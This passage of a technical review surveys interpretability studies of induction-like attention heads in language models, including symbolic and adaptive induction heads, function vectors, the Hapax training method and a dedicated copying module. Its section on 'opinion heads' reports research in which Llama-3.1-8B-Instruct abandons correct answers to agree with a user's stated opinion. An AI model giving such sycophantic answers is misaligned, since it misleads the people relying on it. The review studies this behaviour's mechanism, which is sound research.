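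The middle stage has the two steps of induction, but its matching may be simpler than the name suggests. Yang and colleagues found that the vectors these heads compare mainly represent a token's position within its group. A head could therefore match "the third item in an earlier group" without detecting the sequence A, B, A. It then copies a role rather than a token, so the abstraction may lie mainly in what the head copies. Testing the heads on groups of varying length would help show whether they can match a sequence of roles when position is unreliable.

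Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All of the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had heads of each kind, arranged in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers also found the three stages in puzzles about letter sequences and in analogies based on synonyms or antonyms.

However, a model can solve the main task without the last two stages. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two rules, with one complete group per prompt. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, successive layers gradually rotated the vector at the last position until the model could output the right token.

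To test for abstract roles, Li and Webb replaced the average vector for one role with the average vector for the other and counted how often the answer switched. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, only 5% of answers switched, although the models solved new problems. Training with ten rules raised this to 95%. Networks without attention heads showed the same sign of abstract roles. Success on random tokens therefore does not show that a model uses symbolic induction heads, or even that it represents the roles abstractly.

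### Whether symbolic induction heads are function vector heads

Feucht and colleagues treat symbolic induction heads and function vector heads as the same heads. Yang and colleagues came to nearly the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score correlates with the function vector score at $r = 0.86$, but with the prefix matching score at only 0.11.

The correlation of 0.11 makes it unlikely that symbolic induction heads are the same as the usual induction heads, but it doesn't rule out some overlap. If the model's 5,120 heads included 50 of each kind, and every head either fully qualified or didn't, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about six heads belonged to both groups. The correlation alone therefore doesn't support Yang and colleagues' description of the two groups as disjoint.

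The correlation of 0.86 also needs careful interpretation because Yang and colleagues computed the function vector scores on the same ABA and ABB task, according to the appendix to the paper's first version. Both scores thus measure how a head's output at the end of the prompt affects the choice between the same two rules. The high correlation shows that the same heads carry these rules under both tests, but not that those heads also carry tasks such as "give the antonym" or "answer in English".

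In the analogy tasks, head scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with each other and with the scores from other tasks. Many tasks may therefore share the three stages but use different heads to carry them out.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the connection by intervention in Gemma 2-2B. She gave the model only an unfinished group, so it had no way to know the rule. She then added a function vector, taken from prompts with ten complete groups, to the residual stream:

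| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No function vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Added, with 7 symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Added, with 9 retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector can replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token. This is good evidence that function vectors and symbolic induction heads supply similar information. It doesn't establish that the information comes from the same heads in both cases, because Wessel built the vector from 29 heads, including some outside the seven. She also multiplied the vector by 25, so the result shows the effect of a much stronger signal than the model normally receives.

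Wessel also measured how much the outputs of symbolic induction heads depend on particular tokens. She moved these outputs from a prompt with ten complete groups into one with a single group. The two prompts had either matching tokens or entirely different ones. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA rose to 83% in both cases. Outputs from different tokens gave only 69% of the improvement in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B.

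Symbolic induction heads differ most from concept induction heads in what happens when their output is moved to another prompt. A concept head's output is supposed to bring a particular word with it, as with "child" in the translation experiment, while a symbolic induction head's output should work equally well whichever words the original prompt contained. Feucht and colleagues' claim is therefore well supported for simple rules, where a symbolic induction head supplies much the same thing as a function vector. That doesn't make it a concept induction head, and neither group computed both the symbolic induction and concept copying scores in the same model.

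### Induction heads that take context into account

An abstract match can also determine which token a head copies literally. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* calls such heads "adaptive induction heads". The researchers built sequences from chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in one chunk and "b" in the other, so a head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" will often be wrong. In a harder version, the order of the chunks also formed repeating patterns.

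The researchers selected induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using the usual test on repeated random tokens. They then checked whether each head attended to the successor from the right kind of chunk. Several heads in later layers learned to do so as the sequence went on, but those in earlier layers did not. The researchers reproduced their results in four other models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

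Removing all of the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen models to chance accuracy and severely impaired the largest, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But the experiment removed adaptive and ordinary induction heads together, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive ones contribute.

Adaptive induction heads are ordinary induction heads whose choice among several earlier occurrences of a token also depends on context. Other heads supply that context. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these other heads mostly attends one token back, like a previous-token head. Without this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk.

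Adaptive heads may use context without matching by meaning. In one English example, a traveller sees the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate bridge in San Francisco. The text ends, "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", whereas an ordinary induction head attended about equally to both. A literal match on the nearby word "Alamo", which appears in both sentences, could explain this difference. Replacing the second "Alamo" with "the old Spanish mission" would better test whether the head matches by meaning.

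### Heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines why a model that can answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer after the user suggests it. Its main experiments use multiple-choice questions, mostly from the sciences and medicine. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the selected questions correctly without a suggestion but changed its answer after a statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

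The researchers took each head's output at the last token in the run without an opinion and patched it into the run with one. Many of the heads with large effects were in layer 17 or later. These heads also had large effects when the researchers swapped the labels of two answers, so they seem to retrieve answers in general. The ten strongest heads before layer 17 mattered specifically when the user had stated an opinion, and the researchers call them "opinion heads". Patching four of them reduced the share of answers that agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

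If the opinion names an answer, a head could have this effect by copying the name or letter. The researchers therefore replaced the name with a description that shared no content words with the answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same, and the effects of all early heads correlated at $r = 0.86$ with those in the original experiment, so copying a shared token can't explain the result.

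Seven heads in the same model pass both the prefix-matching and copying tests on random tokens, but none of them is one of the ten opinion heads. The opinion heads do move information about an earlier part of the prompt, but these results give no reason to call this induction. The patching measures what the heads contribute to the answer and doesn't show whether they find the opinion by matching it to anything.

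Opinion heads also don't seem to carry the answer's meaning. In another experiment, the researchers used questions without answer options and moved a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. They measured how much more likely this made the first question's suggested answer. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect of the late retrieval heads. The researchers conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference, something like "the answer the user prefers", which later layers have to resolve within the same prompt.

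That fits the data, but a difference in effect size isn't decisive. The second prompt had its own suggested answer, which the unpatched opinion heads still carried. Opinion heads also act earlier than retrieval heads, so more layers can change or cancel what they write. Moving all ten outputs at once would make the comparison fairer. If the effect remained small, these heads would differ clearly from concept induction heads, whose outputs can bring a word into an unrelated translation prompt.

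The results also don't show where the model connects the description to "hydrogen". Earlier layers might do this before the opinion heads act, or the opinion heads might pass on a reference to the description that later layers interpret. In either case, a head can take part in a process that depends on meaning without doing the semantic matching itself.

### What a random-token test can miss

Because random tokens offer no cue except exact repetition, they give most of these heads nothing to carry:

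| Head | What a suitable test prompt needs | Result on random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | A word or name of several tokens | A few heads also rank high for token copying |
| Function vector | Examples of a task | Some heads show no induction pattern |
| Symbolic induction | Groups that follow the same rule | Scores nearly unrelated to prefix matching |
| Adaptive induction | The same token in different contexts | High, because researchers selected them this way |
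| Opinion | A stated view about the answer | None of the ten heads passes |

A low score is therefore weak evidence of whether a head carries something abstract. The opinion heads are the clearest example. They strongly affect the model's answer even when the opinion and the answer share no words, but a random sequence contains nothing like an opinion.

The copying score also leaves out what later layers do with a head's output, which matters for heads in early or middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion affects the vector at the last token from about layer 12, but the suggested answer becomes visible in the logits only from layer 17. Opinion heads could therefore score near zero on copying even if they did carry a particular token. Prefix matching avoids this problem because it measures only attention, but it counts only attention to the token right after an earlier occurrence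 of the current token.

A head can also pass the test without being purely literal. An adaptive induction head passes when the sequence repeats, and its use of context shows only when the same token has been followed by several different tokens.

Yang and colleagues' patching design changes the rule but keeps the answer the same, which suggests a more direct test for meaning. For concept induction heads, the test would change a word's tokens but keep its meaning. Feucht and colleagues hypothesise that these heads have the same activations when they copy "waxwing" as when they copy its Russian equivalent, "свиристель". If they are right, swapping the heads' outputs between two translation prompts that differ only in this word should leave the translation the same, while swapping them between prompts whose words differ in meaning should change it.

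## Models trained with verbatim copying suppressed

Ablation shows what a finished model can do without certain heads, but not whether the model needed those heads while it was learning. Some of OLMo-2's concept induction heads copied tokens early in training, so literal copying could be a necessary step towards copying by meaning. Researchers can test this by training a model without rewarding literal copying.

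In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with verbatim copying suppressed, using a method they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The latest version of the paper, titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, covers models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. For each size, they also trained an ordinary model on the same data with the same settings.

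### Which tokens count in training

A language model normally learns from every token in its training text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. Hapax leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred together in the same context. With $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, the positions that don't count are

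$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

Suppose a text begins "A waxwing ate the berries" and continues "Then the waxwing flew off". In the second sentence, the rule works as follows:

| Correct next token | Prediction of literal induction | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| w | berries | Yes |
| ax | ax | No |
| wing | wing | No |
| flew | ate | Yes |

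The model still reads the tokens that don't count toward the training loss. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the rule excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, or 31.7%.

Hapax removes the reward for literal induction and also penalizes it. It excludes from the loss every token that literal induction would predict correctly, so literal induction is always wrong on the tokens that remain. The model can therefore lower its loss by avoiding whatever followed the current token earlier. It has to find that earlier continuation to avoid it, which gives the model a reason to keep the matching half of the induction mechanism.

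Hapax also still rewards some copying, because it discourages copying only after an exact match on the preceding token. In the example, the model still benefits from predicting "w" after "the", which requires it to anticipate a second mention of the waxwing. A head that found the first mention by its meaning could help.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried more direct methods. When they penalised prefix-matching attention on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random tokens because it learned to read them from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3 in a 160-million-parameter model, it formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. These failures suggest that models will learn some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss.

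### How much literal copying remains

To measure literal copying, Şahin and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens and checked whether the model predicted the last one. The 1-billion-parameter Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model in relative terms.

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, compared with one in the Hapax model. Two more pairs of training runs gave similar results, with 8 and 9 such heads in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the Hapax models.

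Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six lower the probability of the correct token, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. We would expect this if the model had learned to avoid earlier continuations. Some of the drop in copying may therefore come from heads that suppress it rather than from a missing ability to copy. Removing those six heads together would help test this, because copying should improve if they are suppressing it.

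Hapax also hurts few-shot tasks whose answer is a word in the question. Accuracy at choosing the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1% in the smaller model and from 72.3% to 32.6% in the larger one.

Leaving out almost a third of the tokens could harm a model no matter which tokens are chosen. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while the Hapax model's was 3.76. The difference therefore comes mainly from which tokens Hapax leaves out. The control run ended after about a quarter of the full training, so it didn't test how random omission affects the finished model.

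### Translation, antonyms and other abstract tasks

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 few-shot tasks that normally require an answer from outside the text, such as a translation or a country's capital. Each prompt contained five examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the tasks closest to copying by meaning, along with some that test grammar or knowledge:

| Task | Ordinary, 1B | Hapax, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | Hapax, 2.8B |
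|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 11.0 | 11.9 | 19.2 | 25.1 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| Portuguese to English | 4.7 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Italian to English | 4.8 | 5.1 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Chinese to English | 4.1 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| Polish to English | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Japanese to English | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Indonesian to English | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
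| Antonyms | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Synonyms | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 71.2 | 82.9 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 61.4 |

Hapax did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of these tasks. At 2.8 billion parameters, it significantly improved accuracy on every task in the table except Indonesian and the past tense. Some translations look much like the original word, as with "adresse" and "address", so copying letters could help a model produce them. Copying letters can't explain the results for Chinese and Japanese.

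Accuracy is very low on several of these tasks, though. On antonyms, 2.2% is about 53 correct answers out of 2,398, compared with 17 for the ordinary model. The smaller models have hardly learned to translate or produce antonyms, so their results are weak evidence about either task. The larger model's results for French and Spanish are more informative.

Across all 34 tasks, average accuracy was about the same in the two smaller models, at 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. In the larger ones it was 23.0% and 25.2%. Hapax did much worse on tasks with few possible answers, where the correct answer often appears in the examples and a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the question. For the 1-billion-parameter models, this reversed the result:

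| Task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out of the examples | Hapax, answer kept out of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| News topic | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| A musician's instrument | 23.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

With this change, Hapax did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant, and on all 29 such tasks in the larger model. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of the ordinary model's usual accuracy comes from copying answers from the examples.

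But the new test also favours a model that has learned to avoid earlier continuations. If every example is labelled "positive" and the answer is always "negative", a model can do well by not repeating the label it has just seen. This may be why the larger Hapax model reached 86.7% on sentiment in this test but only 28.8% in the usual test. Translation is a fairer comparison because excluding the answer made no difference to the scores.

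Even when exact repeats are left out of the loss, a model might still learn to copy from near-identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another 1-billion-parameter model with a stricter version of Hapax, which also left out a token if it and its predecessor both resembled the corresponding tokens in an earlier pair (cosine similarity above 0.3 between their embeddings). This criterion is close to the fuzzy induction rule $[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$ that Olsson and colleagues proposed. The stricter version removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and made random copying 89% less accurate than in the ordinary model.

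Average translation accuracy still rose to 7.9%, compared with 6.1% for standard Hapax and 4.3% for the ordinary model. Accuracy rose to 7.3% on antonyms but fell to 23.4% on plurals. The translation result is weak evidence about fuzzy induction between languages, because words in different languages usually fall below the similarity threshold. Training therefore discouraged fuzzy matches within a language far more than between languages.

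Şahin and colleagues also measured in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues had, by how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token. In the two further runs, this improvement settled at 0.42 in the ordinary models but fell below zero in the Hapax models. On tokens that literal induction can't predict, the main ordinary and Hapax models did not differ significantly. Much of the measured improvement in an ordinary model therefore comes from verbatim repetition, which makes the measure weaker evidence that induction heads drive more abstract kinds of in-context learning.

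### Whether concept heads carry the surviving ability

The Hapax results show that a model can learn abstract few-shot tasks without first forming many strong induction heads. In the two further pairs of runs, both kinds of model began to learn these tasks at about the same time. When the examples did not contain the answer, the accuracy of both kinds stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then rose.

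Ablating Pythia-6.9b's token induction heads removed much of its ability to translate. The Hapax models, which share Pythia's design and training data, learned to translate with far fewer strong induction heads. A model with this design and data therefore does not have to depend on such heads for translation, at least at the smaller sizes.

Şahin and colleagues measured concept copying directly. When they ranked heads by the concept copying score, the scores in the Hapax model followed much the same curve as in the ordinary model. This is surprising because the score depends on the second token of a repeated name, which Hapax always leaves out of the loss. Rewards for predicting that token therefore can't explain why the heads formed. They may have formed because they help anticipate a name in a new context or help with translation.

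However, similar scores don't show that concept heads do the translating. The paper describes concept heads as causally important under Hapax but reports no ablation of them. Removing function vector heads damaged abstract tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's results, but function vector heads carry the instruction to translate, so the result doesn't test the heads that carry the word.

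The ordinary and Hapax models may also solve the same tasks in different ways. Removing just the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax models lost accuracy more gradually. Perhaps the ordinary model relies on a record of preceding tokens that the Hapax models don't need. If so, literal induction could still contribute to abstract tasks in ordinary models, even though it isn't necessary for learning those tasks.

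The most useful next experiment would repeat Feucht and colleagues' word-list ablations in both larger models. If the Hapax model can still translate because of its concept heads, removing them should stop it from translating, while removing its remaining token induction heads should make little difference. French and Spanish would be the best languages to test, since accuracy on the others is lower and leaves less room for a measurable drop.

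### A separate module for copying

Instead of discouraging literal copying, Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a dedicated module for it. The module sits beside the usual output layer, above the backbone, which consists of the ordinary transformer layers. At each position $t$, it attends to earlier positions and proposes the tokens it finds there. The model then mixes this proposal with its usual prediction:

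$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t \,:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau), \qquad p(v) = (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here $\alpha_t(\tau)$ is the module's attention to position $\tau$, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on copying, which the model sets separately for each token. Suppose the module gives 0.9 of its attention to earlier occurrences of ax, the usual prediction gives ax a probability of 0.1, and $\lambda_t$ is 0.5. The final probability of ax is 0.5.

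The module resembles an induction head that can only copy literally. Its matching could still be abstract, because training determines where it attends. But if it attended to "maison", it would make "maison" more likely, not "house". A translation that isn't already in the text has to come from the usual prediction.

Godey and Artzi counted induction heads in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 768 heads each. They repeated 64 random tokens and counted heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. Backbones with the copying module had 4 such heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The module therefore seems to take over work that is spread across many heads in ordinary models. Among the full-attention models, the one with the module also copied random sequences better than its ordinary counterpart.

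The models with the module generally did better on other tasks too. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to a better training signal, which reaches the backbone through the module. In a model with 135 million parameters, blocking that signal removed about three-quarters of the improvement in loss. The better results therefore don't show that attention heads no longer needed for verbatim copying took on more abstract functions.

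They did not test semantic copying. They measured how well an English-trained model predicts text in French, Chinese and other languages, but did not test translation. Their design would isolate the module's role in such a test unusually well, because setting $\lambda_t$ to zero switches the module off without changing the backbone, whereas removing an attention head disturbs every later layer. If the model then failed to copy nonsense but still gave synonyms and antonyms as accurately as before, literal copying would depend on the module and the semantic tasks would not. Testing translation this way would require a multilingual model.

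Researchers could also compute the concept copying score in the backbones with and without the module. If concept heads score as high as usual when only four induction heads remain, this would suggest the two kinds of copying develop separately. If their scores also fall, the two kinds probably share more of their mechanism than the ablations in Llama-2-7b suggest.
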